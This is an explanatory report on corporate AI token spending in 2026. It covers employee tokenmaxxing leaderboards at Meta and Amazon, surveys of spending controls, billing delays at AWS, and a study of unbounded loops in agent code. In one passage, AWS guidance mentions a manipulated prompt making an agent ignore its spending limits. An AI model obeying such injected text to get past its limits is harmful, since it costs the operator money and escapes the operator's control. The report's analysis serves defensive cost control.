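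Nobody outside Meta knows what the tokens cost. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, puts the total at $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, which implies an average of about $15 per million tokens. Munis prices the top user's tokens at $5 per million, for a bill of $1.4 million. At that price, all of Meta's tokens would cost $300 million, or closer to $30 million if nearly all of them were cached history at a tenth of the price. Gergely thinks Meta may have paid over $100 million after discounts, which is in line with SemiAnalysis's estimate that Meta provides 3 to 5 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026) put this revenue at more than $30 billion a year in April, so Meta's share would have been around $75 million to $125 million a month.

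Engineers at Meta described much of this use to Gergely as "massive waste". They said that people near the top of the leaderboard produced throwaway work, and that anyone could confirm this by looking up their prompts. One long-serving engineer suspected that Meta wanted the extra activity as training data for its own coding model. In that case the activity would have some value to Meta, but this is one person's guess.

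The employee took the leaderboard down two days after The Information's report appeared, and Meta says it did not ask the employee to do so. But the company had given its staff reasons to compete. The head of personnel had told them that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, and in January Meta introduced larger bonuses for top performers. The chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive. Bosworth said to "keep doing it" with "no limit".

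If Bosworth is right about this engineer, the company pays twice as much for at least five times the work. But he offered no measurements, and an executive's best engineer is not a typical case. At JetBrains, ten times an engineer's usual token use was associated with about 35 per cent more commits. The plausible range was 7 to 109 per cent, so even the highest figure is only about double the output.

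Bosworth had changed his emphasis by April. The State of AI's *Meta Caps Employee AI Usage* quotes a memo in which he told staff that nobody should use AI tools "just for the sake of using them". Meta announced limits on employees' use in June. Gizmodo's *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing* cites a Financial Times report from the same month that Google was restricting Meta's token supply, so a shortage, as well as cost, may have contributed to the change. In September, engineers at Meta learned that token counts and "AI adoption dashboards" would no longer be part of their evaluations.

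### Amazon's leaderboard

Amazon, whose AI programming tool is called Kiro, had a ranking called KiroRank. Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026) reports that employees used another in-house product, MeshClaw, to create agents that could operate workplace software for them. Some employees said that colleagues gave these agents unnecessary tasks to raise their own token counts.

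Amazon had told employees that token counts would not affect their performance reviews, but several suspected that managers looked at the counts anyway. One described "so much pressure" to use the tools, according to a Financial Times report cited in Roytburg (2026), *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*. Employees respond to what they think their managers are watching, so an employer can create a usage target without meaning to.

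Amazon withdrew the ranking in May, telling staff that it had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI. Several employees told 404 Media (*Amazon Shuts Down Internal AI Leaderboard After Employees Cheated*) that they suspected the company withdrew it because it was easy to cheat and encouraged expensive, wasteful use. Some admitted cheating, including one who did so after managers complained that the employee wasn't using AI enough. heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, which also cites the Financial Times, similarly describes employees assigning agents pointless work to improve their rank.

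In a third account, a spokesperson told Business Insider that a group of employees had built the tracker informally and that it "was never intended to promote the use of AI for usage's sake" (*Amazon Shuts Down AI Leaderboard After Employee 'Tokenmaxxing'*, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with the leaderboard's stated goal of encouraging use, although the employees who built it and the managers who welcomed it may have had different aims. Agarwal and colleagues note that by October an Amazon memo was calling token usage a "deeply flawed" measure of how well teams use AI. None of these accounts gives a figure for what the unnecessary tasks cost.

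### Jensen Huang's ratio of tokens to salary

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, made the most quoted argument for heavy spending on the All-In podcast in March 2026. *Nvidia CEO says elite engineers and AI researchers should spend at least* (Buntz, 2026) describes his thought experiment about an engineer who earns $500,000 a year. Huang said he would "go ape" if that engineer had used only $5,000 worth of tokens by the end of the year, and would be "deeply alarmed" if the figure were below $250,000. The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says he'd be "deeply alarmed"* adds his comparison with a chip designer who insists on using paper and pencil instead of design software.

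A few days earlier, he had told an audience at Nvidia's conference that he could imagine giving every engineer an annual token budget worth about half of their base pay, so that they could be "amplified 10 times". That budget was an allowance that engineers could leave partly unspent, but on the podcast he treated the same sum as a minimum.

This figure is very high by most companies' standards. It is about $20,800 a month, nearly 14 times Uber's later cap on a single tool. Even the $5,000 a year that would enrage him is more than the $1,800 to $3,000 that the average developer spends on Claude Code. He did not explain why half of the salary was the right proportion, and Nvidia gains from higher token use because it sells the chips that process the tokens. The remark is good evidence of what some executives hoped for and the tone they set, but it is not evidence that engineers who spend this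 much produce more.

### How a usage target turns a limit into an obstacle

A cap conflicts with a usage target because a manager who has to show that employees are adopting AI sees a person who has reached the cap as a success that the company has interrupted. *Hunting for Tokens*, a newsletter from the data software company dbt Labs, describes executives who think, "I don't want to limit AI adoption, how can I cap token spend?!", but argues that caps help developers learn to use models economically.

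A Salesforce engineer told Gergely that a small program on employees' computers showed each person's spending and the minimum that the company expected, which was $100 a month for Claude Code and $70 for Cursor. The maximums were $250 and $170, but an employee who reached one could continue by pressing a button. Some engineering departments later dropped the maximums to "remove any friction from the development process", but the minimums stayed. Employees could also look up each other's spending, and many aimed for slightly more than the average, which keeps raising the average if enough people do it.

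Targets also weaken the informal checks that might catch failures. Suppose an employee with a monthly minimum of $170 has spent only $40 by the last week of the month, and an agent then loops overnight and uses another $130. The company has lost $130, but the employee has met the target and has no reason to report the loop or set a limit that would have prevented it. A colleague watching the dashboard would see that the employee had met the target, but not that the loop accounted for most of the spending.

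An engineer at Microsoft, which had had a leaderboard since January, told Gergely that they used AI simply to avoid looking like someone who "uses too little AI". The engineer asked the AI questions that the documentation already answered, had it prototype features that nobody intended to build, and gave an agent jobs that were quicker to do by hand, then watched it fail. Those failed runs may have looked like runaway agents in the logs, but the consumption was deliberate. Microsoft later introduced spending limits for its engineers and told them that tokenmaxxing was not the goal, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’*.

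*From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated the effect of such incentives. One language model played an employee who supervised another model's work on real software problems. With instructions to keep the interaction going, the working model used an average of 21,100 tokens per task and solved 48.8 per cent. With instructions to get a correct result economically, it used 9,400 tokens and solved 48.2 per cent. On the hardest group of problems, however, it solved 39.8 per cent with the first instructions and 25 per cent with the second. The simulated employees followed their instructions, so the experiment can show how many tokens tokenmaxxing would use but not how many people would respond to a target this way.

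A fixed token target also becomes easier to reach with each new model release, even if nobody works differently. Agarwal and colleagues found that engineers used about 45 per cent more tokens for the same number of commits in weeks when they worked with a newly released model.

To encourage use, Shopify, an online shopping company, built a token leaderboard in 2025 and openly celebrated the top users. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, asked them what they were building. The company later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. To stop failures, it also installed circuit breakers, which cut off a person's access if their spending jumps within a day. An employee who meant to spend the money can renew access immediately. Thawar told Gergely that the breakers had caught runaway agents and helped the company find bugs in its own systems, though he gave no count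 or cost. Because the breakers respond to sudden jumps and not to steady heavy use, they hardly interfere with efforts to increase adoption.

### The client that reportedly spent $500 million in a month

The largest figure in this debate comes from one sentence in Axios' *AI sticker shock hits corporate America*, from May 2026. An AI consultant told Axios that a client had recently spent $500 million in one month after setting no limits on its employees' Claude licences. Axios did not name the consultant or the client, or cite an invoice or other document. The sentence does not mention agents, so it is unclear whether they accounted for any of the spending.

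Other outlets repeated the story without adding a source. Tom's Hardware's *Mystery company accidentally blew $500 million on Claude AI* and Nolan's (2026) *AI's free-for-all era may be coming to an end* both attribute it to Axios. A later Axios article, *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, describes the client as "a CFO client" and says that the spending was accidental, a word the original sentence did not use. Neither Anthropic nor any possible client appears to have publicly confirmed or denied the story.

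Anthropic's monthly revenue provides a rough check on the claim. Axios reported the company's annualised revenue (its income over a full year at the current rate) at several points, and dividing each figure by 12 gives the monthly amount.

| Time | Annualised revenue | Revenue per month | $500 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | $0.75 billion | 67% |
| Early March 2026 | $19 billion | $1.6 billion | 32% |
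| April 2026 | $30 billion | $2.5 billion | 20% |
| First filing to go public | nearly $50 billion | $4.2 billion | 12% |

April is probably the best match for the month described as "recent" in May. On that basis, one customer would have provided a fifth of Anthropic's income, four to seven times as much as SemiAnalysis's estimate implies for Meta, whose employees were competing to use tokens. At the later, higher revenue rate, the customer would still have spent at least twice as much as Meta.

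The number of users is another difficulty. At Anthropic's average for Claude Code, a bill of $500 million would require at least two million developers. 张's article *从"Token竞赛"到"Token节流"*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, puts spending at the most AI-intensive companies at up to $7,500 per employee per month. Even then, the client would have needed about 67,000 employees all spending that much. People at both the client and Anthropic would also have had to miss spending of almost $17 million a day, or notice it and let it continue.

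The story is still possible. About 360 people using tokens at the rate of Meta's top user would reach $500 million at $5 per million tokens, and a large company without limits could have a few hundred people each running many agents. Anthropic's annualised revenue also grew by $11 billion between early March and April, equivalent to more than $900 million in additional monthly revenue, and that increase could have included a very large new customer. The consultant may also have been describing the list price before a discount, a commitment for a longer period, or some other figure.

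The claim is possible but unlikely as told, and it is too poorly sourced to support any estimate of what missing limits cost. Even if it is true, it does not show whether agents malfunctioned, because the consultant blamed the lack of limits and did not say what the tokens were used for.

### How typical these companies are

The SemiAnalysis report is the main evidence against treating Uber and Meta as typical. Huang, Brookhart, Patel and their team spoke with more than 50 corporate customers online, by phone and at a conference held by the data company Databricks. Most had a hard cap on AI use. The analysts concluded that the reports about Uber and Meta were overstated, and that poor incentives and lax oversight caused what happened there. They did not find these problems at the other organisations.

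The limits they heard about varied widely.

| Company | Monthly budget per employee | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aerospace and defence manufacturer | $250 | use stops, but employees can request more |
| Large pharmaceutical company | $500 | use stops |
| Travel technology company | $200 by default | the company can raise it, to tens of thousands in some roles |
| Cybersecurity company | $800 for juniors, $1,600 to $4,000 for seniors | a manager gets an alert and talks to the employee |

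Budgets at Workday and Stripe were about $2,000. Most employees at many of the companies never came near their limit, but some of the heaviest users at the aerospace manufacturer spent their $250 in four days. Employees also game the limits. If their company's Microsoft subscription includes an unmetered chatbot, they draft their ideas there first and save their metered tokens for Claude or OpenAI's Codex.

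Huang and colleagues give two reasons why a minority of companies set no limit. Some, especially in finance, give employees so little access to AI that the cost is not a concern. Others believe that the extra output justifies the bill. The evidence for the second reason is mostly anecdotal. For example, a recruiter at Amazon said that AI had halved the time it took to place senior engineers.

Payment data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, also suggest that heavy use is rare. The median Ramp customer spends $136 a year per employee on AI, while customers at the 90th percentile spend about $7,300 and those at the 99th almost $90,000. Ramp's customers use more technology than most businesses, so the median elsewhere is probably lower.

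SemiAnalysis is not neutral, since it sells investors a model of AI companies' revenue and used these interviews to argue that spending would keep growing. Its sample was not random, and people who attend a data conference may come from better-organised companies. Its findings don't contradict the basic facts about Uber and Meta, and they confirm some of the details. The interviews do make it doubtful that most large companies were running AI without limits by mid-2026, though they don't show how many had done so a few months earlier.

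Companies that had encouraged use were adding limits during the year. Salesforce had set minimums for its engineers in the spring. In November, Business of GTM's *Salesforce Memo Sets AI Token Budgets of $100 to $1,000* (2026) reported that a company memo set monthly budgets in that range for sales, customer success and services staff. A pilot team had stayed under its budget. Walmart had capped the use of its in-house AI agents by June, according to 张. Peter DeSantis, a senior vice president at Amazon, told Nolan that the same thing had happened with cloud computing, when customers who had enjoyed the freedom "woke up one day" and noticed the cost.

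Some companies still chose not to limit use. Databricks sells a gateway that lets customers cap their employees' AI spending, but its head of engineering, Nikita Shamgunov, said in June that it set no upper limit on AI budgets for its own engineers. He said tokenmaxxing therefore continued there. SemiAnalysis has no limits either, because its top performers use a lot of tokens. A handful of employees spend four- or five-figure sums in a single day, while others spend almost nothing. At a company with spending like that, a runaway run that cost $10,000 could easily be mistaken for one employee's normal use on a busy day.

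## Surveys of spending controls and the delay in providers' billing data

The companies that made the news in 2026 are little guide to how many others could stop a runaway agent. Several firms surveyed businesses about their controls that year, but the results depend heavily on what was asked. In one survey, 55 per cent of respondents chose a control that can interrupt or slow an agent's spending. In another, only 17 per cent could interrupt or slow spending automatically at a limit. A limit may also act too late, because a cloud provider's cost data can be a day old.

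### The VentureBeat survey

*One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports a survey of 107 companies by the technology site VentureBeat. The respondents, who build or manage AI systems as engineers, product managers or directors of data teams, described how they control agent spending.

| Method | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Budget caps or throttling built into a platform | 30% |
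| The company's own gateway | 25% |
| Sending heavy work to cheaper models | about 25% |
| Monitoring after the fact only | 21% |

The shares add up to about 100 per cent, so each respondent probably chose one answer. If so, a company with both a platform cap and a gateway would appear in only one row, and the table would show each company's main method rather than all the methods it uses.

The headline's "one in five" is the 21 per cent in the last row. Switching to cheaper models, the measure in the third row, lowers the price of each call but doesn't end a loop. If the companies in that row have no other control, they and those in the last row make up the 46 per cent of the sample that cannot stop a runaway agent. The 55 per cent in the first two rows is the best estimate of the share that can intervene, although throttling only slows an agent down.

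Even if the 107 respondents were a random sample, the true figure could be anywhere between about 13 and 29 per cent, rather than the reported 21. The figure was 18 per cent among companies with at least 10,000 employees and 23 per cent among smaller ones, or roughly 8 and 15 companies. With groups this small, a gap of less than about 15 points could plausibly be due to chance. Plumb notes that company size had mattered more in VentureBeat's previous survey, a month earlier. Companies are unlikely to have changed that much in a month, so the difference between the surveys may reflect who answered.

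Some of these companies may also have had few agents to stop. About 35 per cent said that at most a quarter of their systems were true multi-step agents.

### Lower figures from finance leaders

The consulting firm Bain surveyed 150 finance leaders at companies in North America and Europe with revenues above $1 billion. Bain's report, *AI Agents Are Spending. Are CFOs in Control?* (Gutierrez, 2026), concludes that financial controls are struggling to keep up. *Agentic AI is spending your clients' money* (Randall, 2026) reports that 30 per cent of those surveyed had fully established spending limits for agents, and 17 per cent could automatically slow or stop an agent that reached its limit. If all of the 17 per cent are also among the 30 per cent, more than four in ten of the companies with limits depend on a person to enforce them.

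The surveys asked different questions, which explains at least part of the gap between 17 and 55 per cent. Bain's figure requires an automatic response, while a VentureBeat respondent could choose the first row because of a cap on one platform. The respondents also knew different things. A finance chief may never have heard of the step limit in a developer's program, and an engineer may know nothing about another department's agents. Some of Bain's companies may not have deployed agents, and so had no need for limits yet. The 17 per cent is probably closer to the share of companies that can stop all of their agents, and the 55 per cent to the share that can stop some of them.

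Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026) reports that most organisations would need at least several working days to halt their use of AI if spending on it went over the approved limit. Pausing AI use is a bigger decision than ending one run, which an engineer might do by hand in a minute, but only after noticing the problem.

Many companies rely on human approval instead. In Bain's survey, 87 per cent of companies with deployed agents require a person to review consequential actions or anything above a set level of risk or spending. This should catch an agent that tries to rent an expensive machine. It could easily miss an agent stuck in a loop, because 3,000 model calls at 50 cents each cost $1,500, but no single call would reach even a $1 approval threshold.

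Although 77 per cent of Bain's respondents had encountered unexpected costs from agents, only 17 per cent were very or extremely concerned about their ability to control the spending. Of those piloting or using agents, 61 per cent said returns had met or exceeded expectations, which may explain why better limits seemed less urgent. But only 6 per cent of all respondents consistently tracked the cost per transaction or workflow, which means many of these judgements about returns must rest on rough impressions.

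### Dashboards, overruns and the wish to move quickly

Companies are more likely to monitor AI spending than to limit it. KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) reports a survey of 204 leaders at large American companies in April and May. Two-thirds had monitoring dashboards, and 36 per cent had direct controls on tokens or usage. KPMG asked about AI in general, so some of these controls may be monthly allowances for employees' chatbot use, which would do little to limit an agent running under the company's API key.

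*The Agent Economy Is Scaling Faster Than It Can Be Metered* (2026), by the technology research firm IDC, reports a survey focused more narrowly on agents. In July, 45.4 per cent of the companies surveyed had real-time dashboards showing token use and cost for each workflow.

| Control | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring dashboards for AI | leaders of large US companies | 66% |
| Real-time dashboards of agents' tokens and cost by workflow | companies worldwide | 45% |
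| Direct controls on tokens or usage | leaders of large US companies | 36% |
| Fully established spending limits for agents | finance leaders, North America and Europe | 30% |
| Automatic slowing or stopping at the limit | finance leaders, North America and Europe | 17% |

The samples differ too much to compare the rows exactly, but their order is plausible because a company generally has to measure consumption before it can limit it. All the figures are self-reported, and IDC has evidence that self-assessment is unreliable here. In its survey, 61.8 per cent of companies placed their cost governance in one of two categories that IDC treats as mature, but far fewer had the dashboards. None of the firms that ran the surveys reports testing whether a company could stop an agent. Bain, KPMG, Deloitte and IDC also sell advice on this, so they benefit when the gap looks large.

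In IDC's survey, 67 per cent of companies exceeded their agent budget by more than 10 per cent over the past year. Runaway runs probably explain little of this. Companies that knew their agent costs spent an average of $117,558 a month, or about $1.4 million a year. A loop costing $50 an hour would have to run for almost four months to add 10 per cent to the annual figure. It would cause the same percentage overrun much sooner at a small company, but at a typical large one an overrun of this size suggests growing use or a poor forecast, as at Uber.

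The FinOps Foundation, a trade association for people who manage technology spending, ran the largest of these surveys. Linux Foundation's *State of FinOps Survey* (2026), the February press release from the Foundation's parent organisation, reports that 98 per cent of the 1,192 respondents were managing AI spending, up from 31 per cent two years before. The full report, FinOps Foundation's *State of FinOps 2026* (2026), shows that the question covered what teams manage today and in the next 12 months, so the 98 per cent may include teams that only planned to manage AI spending. Managing a cost also only means being responsible for it. When the Foundation asked which software features did not yet exist but should, the top request was detailed monitoring of AI spending, including tokens and model requests.

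One respondent, from a technology company, said the priority was getting to market, "so we are limiting guardrails not to slow down innovation and progress". Other leaders have similar priorities. In KPMG's survey, 41 per cent said they would consider using incentives and leaderboards to encourage tokenmaxxing, and 22 per cent were opposed. The motive behind Meta's and Amazon's leaderboards is therefore fairly common, even if few companies have acted on it.

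Companies without spending limits sometimes end up imposing a freeze, which comes late and stops useful work as well as waste. CIO Dive reports that a third of the 396 organisations surveyed by Mavvrik, a maker of cost-management software, had imposed emergency spending freezes as AI bills mounted. Mavvrik has an obvious interest in alarming results, and accounts of them differ. CIO Dive says that nearly half of the organisations took AI costs to their boards, while Smith (2026), in *AI Cost Overruns Force Board Escalations and Spending Freezes*, gives 40 per cent.

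### What a day's delay costs

Even if a company sets a budget with its cloud provider, the budget may act late. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, cost data at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, can take up to 24 hours to appear in Cost Explorer, the tool that shows customers their spending. AWS Budgets, which sends alerts and can trigger actions such as blocking further use, relies on the same delayed data.

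Suppose an agent loops at a cost of $50 an hour and the company has set a budget of $500 for it. Spending reaches $500 after 10 hours, but with a 24-hour billing delay the budget tool does not register this until hour 34. By then the loop has cost $1,700. In general, if the budget is B, the loop costs r per hour, the data are D hours late and the response takes another E hours, the final bill is

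B + r(D + E)

| How the loop ends | Hours after spending reaches $500 | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| A running count blocks the next call | almost none | about $500 |
| An automatic action uses day-old data | 24 | $1,700 |
| An alert uses day-old data, and someone responds 8 hours later | 32 | $2,100 |
| An alert uses day-old data, and the company takes 3 days to pause the agent | 96 | $5,300 |

Lowering the budget reduces the loss, but even with a budget of zero, this loop would spend $1,200 before its first charge appeared in the billing data. A company that cannot accept that loss needs a control that doesn't depend on billing data.

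The delay costs more when an agent keeps starting new machines. If it adds machines that cost $50 an hour at the start of every hour, the first 24 hours cost 50 × (1 + 2 + … + 24), or $15,000. A person who forgets to switch off a machine that costs $1 an hour loses $24 over the same period. Billing systems that were adequate for human mistakes can be far too slow for an agent with permission to create infrastructure. The operator in the DN42 incident learned what the agent had spent from a card charge of $6,531.30.

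AWS's activity log, CloudTrail, is much faster than its billing data. It records a request to start a machine within minutes, so a company with an alert on such requests could learn of a $50-an-hour machine after ten minutes, when it has cost about $8. However, the log doesn't include prices. An alert on very large machines is easy to set up because most agents never need such machines. Model calls are harder to monitor because an agent makes them all day in normal work. A useful alert would have to compare the number of calls with a normal rate, or estimate their cost from the tokens used and current prices.

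In a large account, the size of the budget can matter more than the billing delay. A company with IDC's average spending of $117,558 a month might set an alert at 10 per cent above that. If the $50-an-hour loop starts on the first of a 30-day month, total spending crosses the threshold on day 26. By then the loop has cost about $30,000, and the billing delay adds another $1,200. InfoQ recommends a separate cloud account for each agent workload, so that each can have a much smaller budget. It also suggests anomaly detection for the AI service alone, because a jump that is obvious there can be too small to notice in the company's total.

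### Several platforms without a common meter

A cap built into one platform covers only the work done on that platform. In VentureBeat's survey, 85 per cent of companies used at least two platforms to run agents, and the median company used three. If each of three platforms has a daily cap of $500, an agent that can use all of them can spend $1,500 in a day without exceeding any cap. A company can set each cap to a third of the total it is willing to spend, but then useful work may stop on the busiest platform while the allowances on the other two go unused.

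The company's own gateway can provide a shared count if every model call passes through it. Microsoft notes that LiteLLM, one such gateway, can cap a whole loop with a team budget if all the calls use that team's key. The gateway cannot count calls that bypass it, and companies often don't know about these calls. Only 8 per cent of the companies piloting or using agents in Bain's survey were very confident that they could account for all agent use, including tools that employees had adopted without approval.

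A shared count can also be slightly out of date. By default, Microsoft's TokenOps checks a local copy before each call and updates the shared count afterwards, which avoids a short network delay. If 40 subagents each start a 50-cent call when $1 remains, they can overspend by $19. The strict check, which reads the shared count before every call, prevents this but adds the delay. The $19 error is small compared with the $1,200 from day-old billing data, so the default is reasonable for most work.

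Common standards may eventually make providers' bills easier to combine. FOCUS, a shared format for billing data, has covered tokens since version 1.2, but Microsoft says that a breakdown by type of token is still to come. OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for monitoring software, defines measures for tokens but none for cost or budgets. The Tokenomics Foundation launched on 4 August 2026 to standardise how companies measure token spending. Comparable bills would help a finance department see the total, but they would still arrive after the money was spent.

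### Hard limits and defaults at AWS

AWS offers several kinds of control, and they differ mainly in when they act.

| Control | What it responds to | When it acts | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Budgets alert | cost data | up to a day late | notifies someone |
| AWS Budgets action | cost data | up to a day late | can block further use |
| CloudTrail alert | logged requests | within minutes | notifies someone |
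| Service control policy | type of machine or model | before the request succeeds | blocks forbidden requests |
| Throttling | request rate | as the daily budget runs low | slows the agent |
| AgentCore Policy | limits per cycle, task or day | before each call | blocks calls over the limit |

Only the last of these combines a spending limit with a check before the money is spent. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* advises customers to enforce such limits outside the agent's own loop, so that a manipulated prompt cannot make the agent ignore them. The per-cycle limit covers a single loop, the per-task limit covers everything done for one request, and the daily limit catches heavy use across many tasks. A daily limit of $200 would stop the $50-an-hour loop after four hours, if the check keeps its own running count instead of waiting for the billing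 data.

AWS recommends throttling for sustained high use and cutoffs for individual runaway sessions. This division makes sense because throttling, like any rate limit, doesn't cap the total. Throttling still helps if an agent gets stuck in a loop overnight, since a slower loop wastes less before staff wake up.

A service control policy sets a hard limit on what an agent may do, but not on how much it may spend. If the policy forbids renting large machines, an agent caught in a loop could still start hundreds of small ones, so the company would also need to limit their number.

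Customers have to configure these protections themselves. AWS, for example, describes running agents without budget limits as a common mistake and rates the risk as high, but its guidance leaves customers to choose and switch on the limits. According to InfoQ, AWS also removed the switch for enabling individual models on Bedrock, its service for using AI models, in 2025, so every model is now available by default unless the customer restricts access.

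Attackers stole a three-person agency's access keys and used them to run Anthropic's Claude models. The agency's AWS bill was normally $10 to $15 a month, and the attackers ran up $14,000 in one day, or about $583 an hour. The agency had built a chatbot to use Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest family of models, and expected it to cost less than $100, but the keys gave full access to Bedrock. Restricting them to Haiku would have made each stolen call cheaper, but only a cap on spending or volume would have limited the total.

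Limits in an agent's own program would not have helped the agency, because someone with a stolen key doesn't use that program. OpenAI's kit has such a limit, ten turns by default, and Anthropic's has a dollar limit that is off unless a developer sets it. These limits can stop a company's own agent within minutes if it loops, long before the cost appears in AWS's billing data, but the account needs a separate limit on charges from any other source.

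## Loops without a stopping bound in published agent code

A turn limit in an agent's program can end a loop within minutes, but only if a developer has set one and it covers the code that repeats. In July 2026, Hou and colleagues reported that they had examined 6,549 published Python projects and confirmed 68 loops with no effective bound. The loops were in 47 projects, about 0.7 per cent of those examined. Their method could find only faults that are visible in the code.

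### Exits and bounds

Hou and colleagues define an infinite agentic loop as a feedback path that repeatedly triggers costly or growing operations without an effective bound. Costly operations include model calls, tool calls and runs of other agents. Growing operations add to data that the program carries into the next pass, usually the message history. "Infinite" refers to what the code permits, so a loop that normally ends after two passes still qualifies if nothing in the program would stop it from continuing indefinitely.

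Their main example comes from a project called bisheng. One of its functions sends a conversation to a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. If the reply requests a web search, the function adds the reply and the request to the history and calls the model again. The loop ends when a reply doesn't request a search. This usually happens, but it depends on the model's output, and the code sets no maximum number of searches and no timeout. The code's "break" statement ends only a smaller loop inside the main one.

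A developer might not notice that a loop has no cap on its passes, because ordinary runs end quickly. Suppose each pass has a chance q of ending the loop, independently of the others. The chance of needing more than n passes is then (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 0.9, only one run in 100,000 goes beyond five passes, so testing will probably never reveal a problem. But real passes aren't independent, because the program sends nearly the same text back to the same model. If one customer's document makes the model fail every time, q is zero for that run and the loop never ends. A cap of five passes would stop that run and interrupt only one ordinary run in 100,000.

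### How the scanner works

The researchers' tool, IAL-Scan, reads a project's code without running it.

1. It parses the Python files and records the loops, model and tool calls, additions to stored data, exits and limits.
2. It adds the connections that a framework creates. A developer may register a tool in one file and leave the framework to call it later, so the code contains no direct call to follow. The scanner has models of eight frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI, OpenAI's kit and Microsoft's AutoGen, which runs conversations between agents.
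3. It joins these records into a graph and finds the cycles, meaning groups of operations from which execution can return to its starting point. It leaves out exits and limits at this stage, because they affect how repetition stops and not whether it can occur.
4. For each cycle that reaches a costly or growing operation, it identifies what controls continuation. This may be a fixed rule in the program, the model's output, a tool's result, an error or something outside the program.
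5. It checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. A framework's default limit counts, and so does one that depends on a configuration setting. A limit doesn't count if it is disabled, too weak, or applies to some other part of the program.
6. GPT-5.5 examines the code around each remaining cycle and can discard it, for example because the cycle occurs only in test code. The model cannot add findings.

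Two of the researchers then judged the remaining findings by hand.

The automatic check in step 5 removed few cycles. When the researchers switched it off, the number of candidates rose only from 340 to 365. GPT-5.5 discarded many more, 266 of the 340, but its decisions varied across three runs on the same candidates, in which it kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures.

On the projects with candidates, the scanner took an average of 31 seconds and 4,200 tokens per project, or about two cents at $5 per million tokens. The researchers also asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to find the same faults. Codex used 34 times as many tokens and found 50 of the 68 faults. It ran out of time or failed with an error on 75 of the 264 projects.

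### From 6,549 projects to 68 failures

The projects came from GitHub, a site where developers publish code, and together contained 33 million lines of Python. Each had at least one star, GitHub's equivalent of a like. Hou and colleagues left out tutorials, isolated examples and the frameworks themselves. The static analysis found 340 candidates in 264 projects, and GPT-5.5 reduced these to 74 findings. The two reviewers initially agreed on 94.6 per cent of the 74 and settled the rest by discussion. They confirmed 68 as failures.

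The six false alarms were real loops with limits that the scanner had missed. In one project, for example, a supervising agent had a default limit of three iterations, and another project capped tool calls at two.

| Pattern | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 | 25.0% |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 | 23.5% |
| Conversations between agents without a turn limit | 14 | 20.6% |
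| Workflows that return to an earlier step | 9 | 13.2% |
| Messages that re-enter the agent | 7 | 10.3% |
| Delegation to, or evaluation by, another agent | 5 | 7.4% |

In a conversation between agents, each message prompts another reply. AutoGen lets a developer end the conversation after a set number of turns or when a message passes a test, such as containing an agreed word. Only the turn limit bounds the conversation, because a model might never produce the agreed word.

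LangGraph and AutoGen account for 45 of the 68 failures. Hou and colleagues don't report how many of the projects used each framework, so this count doesn't show that the two are riskier than others.

Hou and colleagues also concluded that 65 of the 68 loops (95.6 per cent) could exhaust an API budget, and that 65 could tie up the model service and deny it to other users. The two counts are probably equal because both effects result from a model call inside the loop. Nineteen loops (27.9 per cent) could fill the model's context window, and five (7.4 per cent) could use up the rate limit of an outside service. The researchers inferred these effects from the code and did not measure actual bills.

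### The loops in LiteRAG and NVIDIA's blueprint

A project called LiteRAG contains a typical retry loop. Its planner requests a plan from a model until the code can parse the answer into a usable form. If parsing fails, the code ignores the error and repeats the request. The planner can also reject a parsed plan and call the model again. The code doesn't count attempts in either case. If each request used 10,000 input tokens and took two seconds, a loop that never succeeded would cost $90 an hour at $5 per million tokens.

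The other example is NVIDIA's reference code for a customer-service assistant. NVIDIA's *Build an AI Virtual Assistant* describes this "blueprint" as a foundation for other companies to customise and provides it "as is". The assistant calls a model inside a loop with no end condition of its own. If the reply contains text or a tool request, the function returns it, which ends the loop. If the reply is empty, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output." to the history and calls the model again. Hou and colleagues class this as a tool-call loop, but it could equally count as a retry, because the code repeats only when the model has not requested a tool.

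The history grows by one short message per pass, so the loop would eventually fill the context window and end, probably with an error. If the conversation starts at 10,000 tokens, each message adds ten and the model can hold 128,000, the loop could run for 11,800 passes before that happens. It would read about 814 million tokens, which would cost $4,070 at the same price, and at two seconds a pass it would take more than six hours. The blueprint is designed to run Meta's Llama models on NVIDIA's graphics chips, so a company that owns the chips would lose computing capacity instead of receiving a bill for tokens.

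Google's command-line agent, Gemini-CLI, had a similar problem, but its developers handled it more safely. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes reports that the model returned empty replies, often after the agent had loaded a large set of files. The link to large inputs suggests the empty replies aren't purely random, so an immediate retry may fail for the same reason. After a fix, the program retries automatically, but if every attempt fails, it shows the user an error and stops.

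### Limits that cover only part of a loop

LangGraph's default limit counts supersteps rather than model calls, as nirgi learned, so it would not stop the retry loop in NVIDIA's blueprint. The whole loop runs inside a single operation and counts as one superstep, however many times it calls the model.

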